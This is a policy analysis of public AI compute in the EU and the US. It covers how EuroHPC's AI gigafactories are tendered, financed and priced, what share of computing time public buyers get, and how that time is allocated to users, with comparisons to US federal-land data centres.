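# Public AI Compute in the EU and the US, and How Shared Access Could Be Governed

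## Public AI compute and the two kinds of facility

AI compute is the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. It is public when a government owns it, pays for it or has a right to use it. For decades, the public's share was in research supercomputers. Governments in the EU and the US are now helping companies build much larger facilities. In the EU, public bodies will buy computing time in up to seven privately run "AI gigafactories". In the US, the federal government leases land to companies that build data centres with private money, and it separately owns computers for research. The public's rights to use the machines differ greatly between a gigafactory and a data centre on federal land.

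### Compute, and why it is scarce

Developers do most of this work on AI accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, of which Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Training produces a model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. For a leading model, this takes many thousands of accelerators weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model. Answering one chatbot question takes far less computation than training, but a popular service answers so many questions that inference also fills whole data centres.

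Training a model and running a finished one have different building requirements. Requests to a finished model are independent, so an operator can spread them over many sites. A training run is one calculation whose parts must keep exchanging results, which is easiest when the chips are close together. This is why the capacity of a single site gets attention. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, links larger single sites to the training of more capable models.

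Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count is nearly useless, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of an Nvidia H100, a GPU released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists about 53,100 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips at a Meta site in Los Lunas, New Mexico, and gives the site 134,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2.5 per chip. At that rate, a facility of 75,000 H100-equivalents would need about 30,000 B300s. EuroHPC, the EU body that runs the gigafactory tender, scores chips by its own benchmark method, so its totals and Epoch's are only roughly comparable.

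Compute on this scale costs more than most organisations could raise. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts the investment in one gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more. In late October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, had cost $23.4 billion so far. A university group can study a finished model by paying for access or by downloading one that its developer has released. To find out how different training would have changed the model's behaviour, the group has to train models itself. For large models, it would have to rent compute from a cloud company, work with a developer or apply for time on a public machine.

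Scarcity is also the EU's stated reason for wanting bigger facilities. In the recitals of *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which gave gigafactories their legal basis, the Council of the European Union argued that Europe's most advanced existing sites can develop "mainly middle-range AI models". It expected the next generation of frontier models to require at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful of those sites has.

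### The facilities

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers together with its member countries and gives researchers, companies and public bodies time on them. According to its *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), its board consists of the European Commission, three private members and 38 Participating States, some of them outside the EU. EU programmes provide about €4.1 billion, and national contributions must at least match that amount.

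An AI factory is a EuroHPC site that combines an AI-capable supercomputer with support for its users. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports 19 AI factories and 13 "antennas" that complement them, and describes the support for start-ups and small companies as free. JUPITER in Germany is the most powerful machine in the network. A second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027.

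An AI gigafactory is a much larger, industry-led facility. EU law defines it as a site able to handle the whole life cycle of very large AI models, from development to large-scale inference. A private consortium raises the money, builds the facility and runs it. The EU and Participating States agree in advance to buy part of the computing time, and the EU's payments are capped at 17% of the computing infrastructure's cost. No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) closed to bids for the three large sites on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC has moved the deadline for the four medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed longer to get the money through their national budgets.

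A federal-land data centre is a private project on land leased from a federal agency. The developer finances and runs the data centre and finds the customers. The main landlord so far is the Department of Energy, which has large former nuclear sites to redevelop.

The US government also owns research computers outright. The largest are in the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois, and scientists apply for time on them. Two newer programmes affect who gets such time. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers researchers computing that agencies and companies contribute, and the Genesis Mission links the department's computers and data for AI-driven science.

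### Public money, public land and a public right of use

People call all of these facilities public infrastructure, but "public" can refer to three separate things. Public money means that taxpayers pay for part of the facility or part of its output. Public land means that the government owns the land. A public right of use means that a law or contract entitles a public body to run work on the machines or let others do so.

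None of these guarantees the others. Funding does secure use in a gigafactory, because the Council of the European Union made the access time of the EU and the Participating States directly proportional to what each of them pays. The rest of the machine is for commercial use by the consortium and its customers. Providing land does not by itself secure computing time. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a very large data centre on the department's land at Portsmouth, Ohio. On research use, the department said only that the site "could have dedicated support of advanced research", which gives scientists no basis for applying for time.

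Private developers are used to running their work on chips that another company owns. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a data centre in Memphis where SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares them with Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection. Contracts determine who can use the chips, and the same will be true for a public body in either kind of facility.

| Facility | Public money | Public land | Public right of use |
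|---|---|---|---|
| AI factory (EU) | Yes: the EU and Participating States pay for the supercomputer | Depends on the host | Yes, on application |
| AI gigafactory (EU) | In part: public bodies buy computing time, and the consortium pays for construction | Not required: the consortium provides the site | Yes, for the time that public bodies have bought |
| Federal-land data centre (US) | Private finance builds the data centre | Yes | None from the land itself: the lease would have to grant it |
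| Government research computer (US) | Yes | Usually, at a national laboratory | Yes, on application |

Most customers of both gigafactories and federal-land data centres will buy computing time from the operator at the going price, which requires no public right of access.

### How large the facilities are

EuroHPC measures gigafactories against JUPITER, which it puts at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. At full size, a medium gigafactory must have at least 75,000 and a large one at least 100,000, so seven sites would together have at least 600,000, or 25 times JUPITER's capacity. Consortia may build beyond these minimums, but without extra EU money. The first phase requires only 25,000 H100-equivalents at a medium site, about the size of JUPITER, and 40,000 at a large one, for a total of 220,000 across all seven. The EU's current budget has money only for this phase. Expansion to full size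 depends on the next budget, which starts in 2028.

These are big machines by European public standards. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports JUPITER in fifth place in the November 2026 TOP500, the standard list of the world's fastest supercomputers. But the list ranks only systems whose owners submit results, and most big commercial AI sites are missing from it. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the commercial site Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, nearly two and a half times the minimum for all seven full gigafactories. Epoch AI has also converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, apparently as of the end of 2025.

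*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's finding that more than 60 very large sites held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world total. That implies a worldwide capacity of somewhere near 44 million H100-equivalents, and 600,000 would have been about 1.4% of it.

For American campuses the customary measure is electric power. A full gigafactory must support a computing load of 120 megawatts (MW) if it is medium-sized and 150 MW if it is large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gave the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, 1,037 MW in operation in early November, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Stargate Abilene at 824 MW; the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. (An undated Epoch AI page has Colossus 2 in first place with 1,246 MW, so the order at the top is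 unsettled.)

The development planned at Portsmouth would be far larger than any of these. SB Energy, part of the Japanese SoftBank group, plans 10 gigawatts of data centres there, almost ten times the capacity of New Carlisle. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch recorded at Abilene in October, 10 gigawatts would run about 12 million H100-equivalents, as many as all the sites in Liang's report combined. This estimate is rough, because newer chips would do more per megawatt and cooling would use some of the power. Still, it suggests that the 10 gigawatts is an ambition for many years ahead. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy expected construction to begin within the year.

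The record for private computing capacity at a single site will keep rising while Europe builds. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024. EuroHPC planned to choose its consortia in early 2027 and allows 18 months for the first phase, which suggests the facilities will open in the second half of 2028. Even if the record grew at half its recent pace, it would more than double by then.

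The minimum size for a gigafactory, three to four times that of the best AI factory, seems a poor estimate of what frontier training requires because it is based only on Europe's own facilities. Gigafactories of that size would be a large step up for European researchers and companies, many of whom need only a small part of such a machine, but they would not give a European developer as much compute as the leading American developers have.

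### Compute as a means of governing AI

Governments also have reason to care who holds compute because it is one of the few ingredients of AI that they can monitor and control. The standard statement of this idea is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues. They observed that large clusters are hard to hide, that chip owners can deny others access, which is impossible with a published algorithm, that chips can be counted, and that very few companies make the advanced ones. A government can therefore use compute to see who is developing what, to steer capacity towards users it favours, or to restrict projects it thinks dangerous. They also warned that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

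Outsiders can observe part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and other evidence, covered an estimated 44% of it, at 86 sites, by September 2026. But only someone who knows a site's customers can tell whose model is being trained there. This matters because, as Epoch AI has argued, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

Much of the debate since 2024 has been about whether compute is a good measure of danger. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), criticized rules that apply only to models above a fixed amount of training compute, arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), added that developers can now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when it is used,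 so the size of the training run is a less reliable guide to what a system can do. Both objections are strong against thresholds, but they weaken the case for allocating compute much less, since a researcher without compute can neither train a large model nor run one at length. The gains Ord describes also make inference capacity more valuable than it was.

Governments use public compute to shape AI mainly by deciding who gets it. They can give computing time to safety researchers or small companies without forbidding anything to anyone else, but the choice still affects the direction of the field. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a European digital-policy group, objects that building very large facilities ahead of demand also steers the field, because it assumes that Europe's companies and researchers will want this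 kind of computing at this scale. If they do not, the consortia will have to find other customers, which Open Future expects will likely include the American cloud companies that the EU wants to depend on less.

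## How EU gigafactories are paid for, and how much computing time the public gets

A gigafactory consortium has to finance its whole facility upfront. The EU and the Participating States pay for their computing time over five years, once the machines are running. Even if the EU spent up to its 17% cap, it would get only roughly 6% of the computing time at a price of €2 an hour for each H100-equivalent.

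### Buying time instead of owning machines

Article 12b of the Council of the European Union's gigafactory regulation allows EuroHPC to support a gigafactory in two ways. In the first, EuroHPC pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure (IT CAPEX) and owns the corresponding share of the infrastructure for at least five years. If it then transfers its share to the consortium, it receives the share's remaining value as further computing time. In the second, EuroHPC commits in advance to buying computing time worth up to the same 17%. In both cases, one or more Participating States must contribute at least as much as the EU, and the consortium covers the rest of the investment and all the running costs.

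IT CAPEX is a much narrower category than the total cost of a gigafactory. In an FAQ written before the call, EuroHPC JU counted processors, memory, storage, networking, racks, software, and the cooling and power systems that serve the racks as IT CAPEX. The building and general utilities do not count.

At that stage EuroHPC planned to let each consortium choose its form of support. The choice would have mattered to builders because part-ownership brings cash at the start, while a purchase brings it years later. For a consortium that borrows at 8%, €200 million paid over five years, starting 18 months after signature, is worth only about €150 million on the day of signature. EuroHPC planned to allow for this by including the cost of capital when it calculated the size of a purchase.

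The July 2026 tender offers only the purchase of computing time, known as the off-take model. EuroHPC JU said in the tender that it wants gigafactories to be mainly industrial projects, with public authorities as a "strategic anchor customer" whose early commitment lowers the risk for everyone else. A bank can lend against a signed government contract. The off-take model also protects the public buyer, because payments start only when the facility works and the EU does not end up owning part of an ageing machine. But the consortium gets no public money while it is buying the chips, when it needs cash most.

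### From the tender to the first payment

Each state that wanted to take part had to sign a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC before the call opened and commit money for a site on its own territory. According to EuroHPC JU, the commitment binds the state if a winning project is in that country and otherwise lapses. The states have no role in choosing the winners, partly because EU State aid rules restrict the help that governments may give to particular companies. EuroHPC wants it to be clear that no government picked the company it is paying.

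EuroHPC then buys on behalf of all of them. Independent experts assess the bids, a financial institution examines the business plans, and EuroHPC's board ranks the results. Each winner signs two contracts together. The framework contract sets the general terms, including quality of service, and the first specific contract orders the computing time for Phase 1 and fixes its budget. Countries that host no gigafactory can order time through their own specific contracts.

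After signing the framework contract, the consortium has up to 18 months to install the Phase 1 machines and pass a technical audit. Payments then run for five years, so the contract lasts six and a half years.

Phase 2 has no fixed starting date. When the EU has the money, it will sign further specific contracts, and the consortium will have 12 months to expand to full size. These later purchases have to fit into the time left on the framework contract. If a consortium signs in mid-2027 and finishes its expansion at the end of 2029, about four years will be left.

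### The two lots and the two phases

The tender has one lot for medium sites and another for large ones. The sums below are only the EU's share, and Participating States must at least match them.

| | Medium site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Phase 1 minimum, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| EU payment in Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
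| Full-size minimum, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Further EU payment in Phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |
| EU ceiling for both phases | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |

The current EU budget, which ends in 2027, covers only the first €1 billion. According to EuroHPC JU, the other €4 billion depends on the EU adopting its 2028–2034 budget and the related spending programmes, creating a successor to EuroHPC and approving the spending, and on each consortium meeting its contractual targets. National contributions to Phase 2 are also only indicative. Bidders must submit a binding roadmap to full size, but the 12 months for expansion begin only when the money arrives, so a gigafactory could stay at its Phase 1 size for a long time.

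Most headlines put gigafactory funding at €30 billion. Quartz (2026) broke this down into up to €10 billion of EU and national funding and at least €20 billion of expected private investment. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) pointed out that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion. The national match brings that to roughly €2 billion, a fifth of the maximum public funding.

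Adding the public and private sums together as investment is also misleading. Seven sites at €4–5 billion each would cost €28–35 billion, and under the off-take model the consortia have to raise all of it. They receive the public money later, as a customer's payment for computing time.

### What the money buys

Bidders propose their own prices, so nobody outside the tender yet knows what share of a gigafactory's computing time the public will get. For a large site in Phase 1, the EU and the host country together pay €400 million. At an assumed price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, that buys 200 million hours. One chip running without a break for five years supplies 43,800 hours, so the purchase equals the five-year output of about 4,570 chips, or 11% of the 40,000 that the site must have. At €3 per hour, the share is under 8%.

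| Public purchase (EU and national) | At €2 per hour | At €3 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Large site, Phase 1: €400 million | 4,570 chips, 11.4% of the minimum | 3,040 chips, 7.6% |
| Medium site, Phase 1: €200 million | 2,280 chips, 9.1% | 1,520 chips, 6.1% |
| All seven sites, Phase 1: €2 billion | 22,800 chips, 10.4% | 15,200 chips, 6.9% |
| All seven sites, full size: €10 billion | 114,200 chips, 19.0% | 76,100 chips, 12.7% |

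In Phase 1, the EU and the participating countries would together get slightly less computing capacity than JUPITER has, spread over seven places. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the next EU budget provides everything and that governments match it. It also spreads all the purchases over five years. A shorter second phase would give the public more chips at a time, but for fewer years.

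The 17% cap applies to spending, so the share of capacity the EU gets depends on the hourly price. If €200 million is exactly 17% of a large site's IT CAPEX, the equipment cost €1.18 billion, or about €29,400 per H100-equivalent. Spread over 43,800 hours, that is €0.67 an hour. At this price, the EU's 17% of the cost would buy 17% of the time, and the EU and the host country together would have 34%. But €0.67 covers only the equipment. The operator also has to pay for electricity, the building, staff and interest, cover unsold hours, and make a profit. At €2 an hour, the EU's share falls to 5.7%, and the host country gets the same.

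The cap can also reduce the payment, because the EU contributes the fixed amount or 17% of IT CAPEX, "whichever is lower". A consortium needs €1.18 billion of IT CAPEX to receive the full €200 million. If only Phase 1 equipment counts, a consortium that installs no more than the minimum could fall short of that. Epoch AI's estimates for Stargate Abilene work out at roughly $24,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings, though chips would probably cost more at a much smaller European site.

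A large gigafactory would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment alone to receive the full €1 billion, while EuroHPC's estimate for an entire site starts at €4–5 billion. The EU could spend its full €5 billion across all seven gigafactories only if the equipment cost €29.4 billion, almost all of the headline figure. The €10 billion of public funding is therefore an upper limit that the programme may well not reach, even with a generous budget after 2027.

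The assumed price of €2 may be low because EuroHPC is buying services as well as hardware. EuroHPC JU sorted gigafactory services into three layers: managed access to the hardware, a platform with ready-made tools for developing models, and finished AI services for organisations without AI specialists. At large sites, 60% of the first purchase is for the first two layers and 40% is for the third. At medium sites, the split is even. EuroHPC pays the platform price even for users who want only the hardware. The extra service should be useful to a town council or a small company, but an expert research group would get more hours for the same money by renting hardware alone.

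EuroHPC expects the large discounts that big, long-term customers usually get, and it scores bids partly on price. It adjusts prices for the performance of each chip, so a bidder cannot look cheap by offering slow hardware. Each price holds for the whole contract, and in Phase 2 the price per unit of performance may not exceed the original one. This protects the public if compute becomes scarcer. But if market prices fall steeply, as they have tended to do with each new generation of chips, the public could pay more in the last years of the contract than a new customer would.

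The timing of the hours also matters. Two hundred million hours would fill a 40,000-chip machine for about seven months, enough for a few very large training runs. Spreading the same hours out as a steady supply of 4,570 chips would suit many smaller projects better. When a public user needs a large part of the machine at once, the consortium must try to provide it as a single block, but only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. Public users who hope to train a large model therefore depend on whether the operator is willing to displace its commercial customers.

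### The state of bidding

The European Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December 2026 after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It did so on 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline. Companies seldom submit bids of this size early, so the absence of bids by then is weak evidence of a lack of interest.

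On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium-site bids again, to February 2027. It also discarded every draft and finished bid in its system for technical reasons, so bidders for both medium and large sites had to submit them again. By 5 December, EuroHPC had not published the number of bids for large sites.

There is more information about who intended to bid. An informal call for expressions of interest had drawn 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, with possible sites in ten countries, among them Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain. The contenders that have since come forward are far fewer:

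- In Spain, the state technology company SETT, Telefónica, the construction group ACS, Santander, Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government have formed a consortium. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described it in September as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. Three weeks earlier, as Europa Press' *López confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras gigafactorías* (2026) recorded, the minister Óscar López had been "absolutely convinced" that Spain would host one of the first gigafactories. The land at Móra la Nova, more than 132,000 square metres, became available in mid-November, when the Catalan government approved its sale, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).
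- Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the AI cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy-storage maker Skeleton plan a joint facility. Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026) lists sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.
- Portugal's bid is for a site at Sines, on the Atlantic coast. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) puts the national money for computing time at up to €200 million, which is the match that a large site needs in Phase 1.
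- In Germany, Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits were both in the running in July, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. Polarise (2026), a cloud company in Düsseldorf, announced that it intended to bid as part of a consortium.

These are announced plans, and some may not have become bids. The Spanish group is unusual in having public bodies among its members. Their stake would also be public money, but under this tender public bodies get computing time only by buying it, so a shareholding alone would not give Spanish researchers any.

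The Commission expected award decisions by early 2027 and construction to start the same year, according to its launch announcement, reproduced by the European documentation centre CDE Almería. That timetable was based on all bids arriving by 12 November. If EuroHPC needs two to four months to evaluate the medium sites, it will choose them between April and June 2027, and they might not open until late 2028. The Phase 1 money comes from the budget that ends in December 2027, so there is little room for further delay.

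### Whether the facilities will find customers

Public purchases leave about nine-tenths of Phase 1 capacity for the consortia to sell. At €2 an hour, seven fully booked Phase 1 sites would earn about €3.9 billion a year, including €0.4 billion from the public. At full size, they would earn €10.5 billion a year, with at most €2 billion from the public, so other customers would have to spend about €8.5 billion a year to keep them fully booked.

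A gigafactory can cover its costs without selling all of its computing time, but the margin is not large. A full-size gigafactory that cost €5 billion would have to sell about 57% of its time at €2 per chip-hour to recover that sum in five years, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. The five-year test is somewhat too strict because the building will last longer, though the chips may not earn much after that.

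Open Future objects for this reason that the EU is building ahead of demand. Ramon López de Mántaras, who founded the AI institute of Spain's national research council, also doubted that such facilities are viable, and compared a gigafactory to a petrochemical plant rather than a car factory (interview in Castaño, 2026, *Ramon López de Mántaras, expert en IA*).

The evidence offered that customers would rent computing time from the gigafactories is limited. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the private sector's response to the plan "overwhelming" in a speech quoted by Open Future. But the 77 proposals came from organisations that wanted to build gigafactories with public support, so they reveal little about who would rent the machines. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, notes that the EU relies on other countries for over 80% of key digital products,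 services, infrastructure and intellectual property. This is good evidence that Europe is dependent, but weaker evidence that customers are waiting, because a company that already rents American computing has what it needs unless it cares who controls the machines.

The bidders are counting on customers who do care. Nokia's Mikko Hautala said that "Europe's AI ambitions depend on infrastructure it can trust" (quoted in Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). Some potential users agree. The European AI Forum, an association that represents over 3,000 European AI companies, fully supported the plan and urged EuroHPC to protect European sovereignty when it chooses the winners (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026). This is closer to evidence of demand, but supporting a facility costs nothing, and many small companies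 could use the EU's share free of charge. Signed contracts with commercial customers would be far more convincing, and those reviewing the bids' finances should look for them.

The off-take model puts most of this risk on the consortia. If a gigafactory never opens, the EU and the host country owe it nothing. If it opens but attracts too few commercial customers, the public still gets the computing hours it pays for, as long as the operator stays in business. A government might feel obliged to rescue a prestigious facility that was failing, and the 17% cap would not prevent a country from using its own money to do so, within State aid rules.

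Another complaint is that the scheme is too small. In July, Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, contrasted the ambition of rivalling the US and China with the €1 billion committed and noted that the chips would still be American. The Commission has treated the chips as a supply problem. It signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give consortia access to hardware, and it allows part of the equipment budget to go to European start-ups, as CDE Almería reports. Splitting a project among countries could also weaken it. A multi-country bid needs only one site with 75,000 H100-equivalents and may count smaller sites towards its total, and the EU divides its purchase among the sites. Using several sites brings more governments and more electricity into a project, but a training run that needs tightly connected chips gains little from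 a second site in another country.

The programme is also late. The Commission first presented the idea in February 2025, and EuroHPC JU planned to open the call in February 2026 "or later", but it opened on 30 July. The Portugal Brief reported that Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce named bureaucracy as the main concern of German investors looking at Sines. EuroHPC says the latest delay gave governments time they needed to pass their budgets, which is a fair explanation because a bid cannot win without a national commitment. The delay harms users, who wait longer for machines whose minimum size stays fixed while the leading companies' sites keep growing. A consortium that buys later does get newer chips, and can reach the minimum with fewer of them.

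A last objection is that the money will go to companies that need it least. Telefónica, Santander, Deutsche Telekom and Nokia are among the largest companies in their countries, and a tender that requires billions of euros in private capital was likely to attract such bidders. EuroHPC's defence is that bidders compete on price and must offer discounts in return for an early commitment. This defence depends largely on whether the discounts are real. If a consortium charges public users the same as a commercial customer of similar size, it gains only the security of an early contract, which is the stated purpose of the scheme. If it charges them more, it receives a subsidy, which outsiders can detect only by comparing the winning prices with commercial ones.

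## Who may use the EU's public computing time, and how it is awarded

The EU and the Participating States each control the gigafactory computing time they pay for. EU law determines who is eligible for the EU's share and who gets it free, while governments set their own rules for their shares. EuroHPC's AI factories are the closest guide to how the EU's share will work. A start-up can get a small amount of free time there within two working days. Scientists with very large projects on the same network of supercomputers wait six months for a decision.

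### Who is eligible, and who pays nothing

The EU's part, which the gigafactory regulation calls the Union's access time, is open to users who live or are based in an EU country. It is also open to users in countries associated with Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme or the Connecting Europe Facility, the EU programmes for research, digital technology and infrastructure. In Article 12b, the Council of the European Union made the time free for three groups:

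- entities governed by public law, such as ministries, town councils and state universities
- industrial users, for research and innovation that one of the three programmes funds or that has a Seal of Excellence, a label for good proposals the EU had no money left to fund
- small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and scale-ups, which are young companies that are growing fast, for their own innovation.

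A large company with no EU-funded project can be eligible, but it has no right to free time, and the regulation does not set the price it would pay. Eligibility is less clear for private non-profit institutes. A foundation that studies AI safety, for example, is not an entity governed by public law and may not count as an industrial user or an SME, so its access may depend on a broad reading of the categories.

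The limits of "innovation" are also unclear. A start-up that trains a new model is plainly innovating. If it then serves the model to paying customers every day, it is running a business, and free computing would give it an advantage over competitors that pay for theirs. Gigafactories are meant for large-scale inference as well as training, so EuroHPC will have to decide early where innovation ends.

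EuroHPC's Governing Board must also reserve computing resources for EU-funded research and innovation projects, with guaranteed availability and priority in scheduling. The regulation doesn't specify the size of the reserve. The board can write special rules for security-related projects and for projects it considers strategic for the EU.

The board must also monitor how much time different types of users get, and correct the shares if they are significantly out of line with demand. This duty is hard to apply because the paragraph refers to types of users, but the passage it appears in lists only where users may be based. The board will have to define the types before it can measure their shares. Demand is also an awkward standard, because if universities ask for nine-tenths of the hours, giving them nine-tenths counts as balanced, even if few small companies have heard of the scheme. The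 board will at least have data, since each gigafactory's hosting entity must report on the use of the EU's time by 31 January every year.

### Time that belongs to the states

At least half of the public hours will belong to the Participating States and fall outside these rules. Before the call opened, EuroHPC JU told governments that they would decide how to manage, allocate and use their hours. Its preliminary slides, *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), also gave all public buyers the right to resell or sublicense their time. One government could give all its hours to universities while another sold hours to local companies. EuroHPC JU could use the same right to charge eligible users who do not qualify for free time.

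Access will therefore depend partly on where a user is. A university in a host country can apply for the EU's hours and, if its government opens them to universities, the national ones, while a university in a country that has bought nothing has only the EU's. Existing EuroHPC supercomputers already divide time between European and national users. For example, 35% of the Czech supercomputer Karolina is reserved for EuroHPC's calls, according to *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* by IT4Innovations, the centre that runs it.

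States may also give EuroHPC some of their time on a gigafactory, an AI factory or another EuroHPC supercomputer, and EuroHPC must then use it mainly for start-ups and SMEs. They can do the same with time on a national machine that has a EuroHPC seal, which requires the machine to be at least as powerful as one of EuroHPC's own supercomputers. This time does not count towards a state's contribution to EuroHPC, even though the state has paid for it, so EuroHPC should expect to receive mostly hours that national users do not want.

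### Three kinds of service

EuroHPC JU is buying a fixed mix of gigafactory services, and the tender describes a different kind of user for each. A user who gets time at a gigafactory will therefore not necessarily get direct control of its chips.

| Service | What the user gets | Intended users | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed hardware | Accelerators, storage and networking, with software for scheduling jobs | Expert groups that install their own software | 50%, together with the development platform | 60%, together with the development platform |
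| Development platform | Ready-made programming environments, tools for tracking experiments and ways to put a finished model online | Scientists, data scientists and AI developers | Included above | Included above |
| Ready-made AI services | Models that are already running, translation, document analysis, safety filters and compliance tools | Public administrations and SMEs without AI specialists | 50% | 40% |

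The percentages are shares of the computing time in the first contract. EuroHPC and the states may vary them by up to 10% in that contract and change the mix in later ones. If every hour cost the same, about 44% of the EU's Phase 1 time across the seven sites would go to ready-made services.

That seems a large share to fix before anyone has applied. A town council that wants to translate documents can buy a finished service from many suppliers, while a research group that needs thousands of connected chips has far fewer alternatives. EuroHPC can change the mix later, which is valuable if it uses evidence from the first applications to do so.

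### How AI factories award time today

AI factories have separate routes for companies and for science. A company chooses one of three access modes based on how much computing it needs.

Playground is for beginners and small projects. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, a company can apply at any time with a short form explaining why its project is relevant. The company chooses one machine and requests access for one, two or three months. EuroHPC reviews applications in the order they arrive, checking that the company is eligible and the project is technically suitable. It does not compare projects with each other. The hosting AI factory helps new users get started.

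Companies with some experience of supercomputers can use Fast Lane, which provides up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). That is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months, and would cost around €100,000 at €2 per GPU hour. It would suit a company adapting an existing model to its own data, but is far too little to train a large model from scratch.

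A company that needs more than 50,000 GPU hours has to use the Large Scale mode, which lasts up to a year according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Proposals are due twice a month, and a panel of experts evaluates them after each deadline. Universities, research institutes and public authorities cannot use any of these three modes. They apply to a separate call for AI in science and collaborative EU projects, which is also open to companies working on EU-funded research.

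The table combines these rules with the review times for science from *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (Pelegrin, 2026) and the Large Scale waiting time from *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025), a report for the think tank interface. The last two rows cover EuroHPC's general supercomputing calls, which predate the AI factories.

| Access mode | Main users | Length of award | How EuroHPC decides | Time to a decision |
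|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | New users from start-ups and SMEs | 1–3 months | Basic checks, in order of arrival | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Start-ups and SMEs with some experience | 1–3 months | Basic checks, in order of arrival | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 3, 6 or 12 months | Expert panel | 10 working days |
| AI for science and EU projects | Universities, public bodies, EU-funded projects | 12 months | Peer review | 1 month |
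| Regular | Large scientific computing projects | 12 months | Peer review, twice a year | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | The largest scientific projects | 12 months | Peer review, twice a year | 6 months |

Companies can apply for Playground or Fast Lane on any day, but a scientist who misses a deadline has to wait for the next one before the review begins. For the Regular and Extreme Scale calls, that can add almost half a year to the waiting time.

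Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), EU-funded research projects and winners of certain European Innovation Council awards for start-ups skipped further review and had priority. This avoids judging the same project twice, but a panel that awards research money may have paid little attention to how much computing a project needs. Giving some projects priority also makes the others wait longer.

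The same policy let companies use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of the machines for industrial innovation, and allowed up to 25% for AI for science. On Karolina, where EuroHPC has 35% of the capacity, 30% of that share is about a tenth of the whole machine. EuroHPC issued a revised policy in December 2025, so these percentages may have changed.

All of this time is free. In return, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, users agree to acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, contribute to events that publicise the results and submit a report when the award ends. EuroHPC could learn which kinds of project use their hours well by comparing these reports with what applicants promised.

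### How much time users have received

*The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) reports that 2,334 projects received about 145 million node hours on EuroHPC machines between December 2021 and October 2025, or around 50 projects a month with an average of 62,000 node hours each. A node is one server in a supercomputer. Two-thirds of EuroHPC's nodes had no GPUs at that time and the rest had about four each, so converting the total to GPU hours would require knowing which nodes the projects used.

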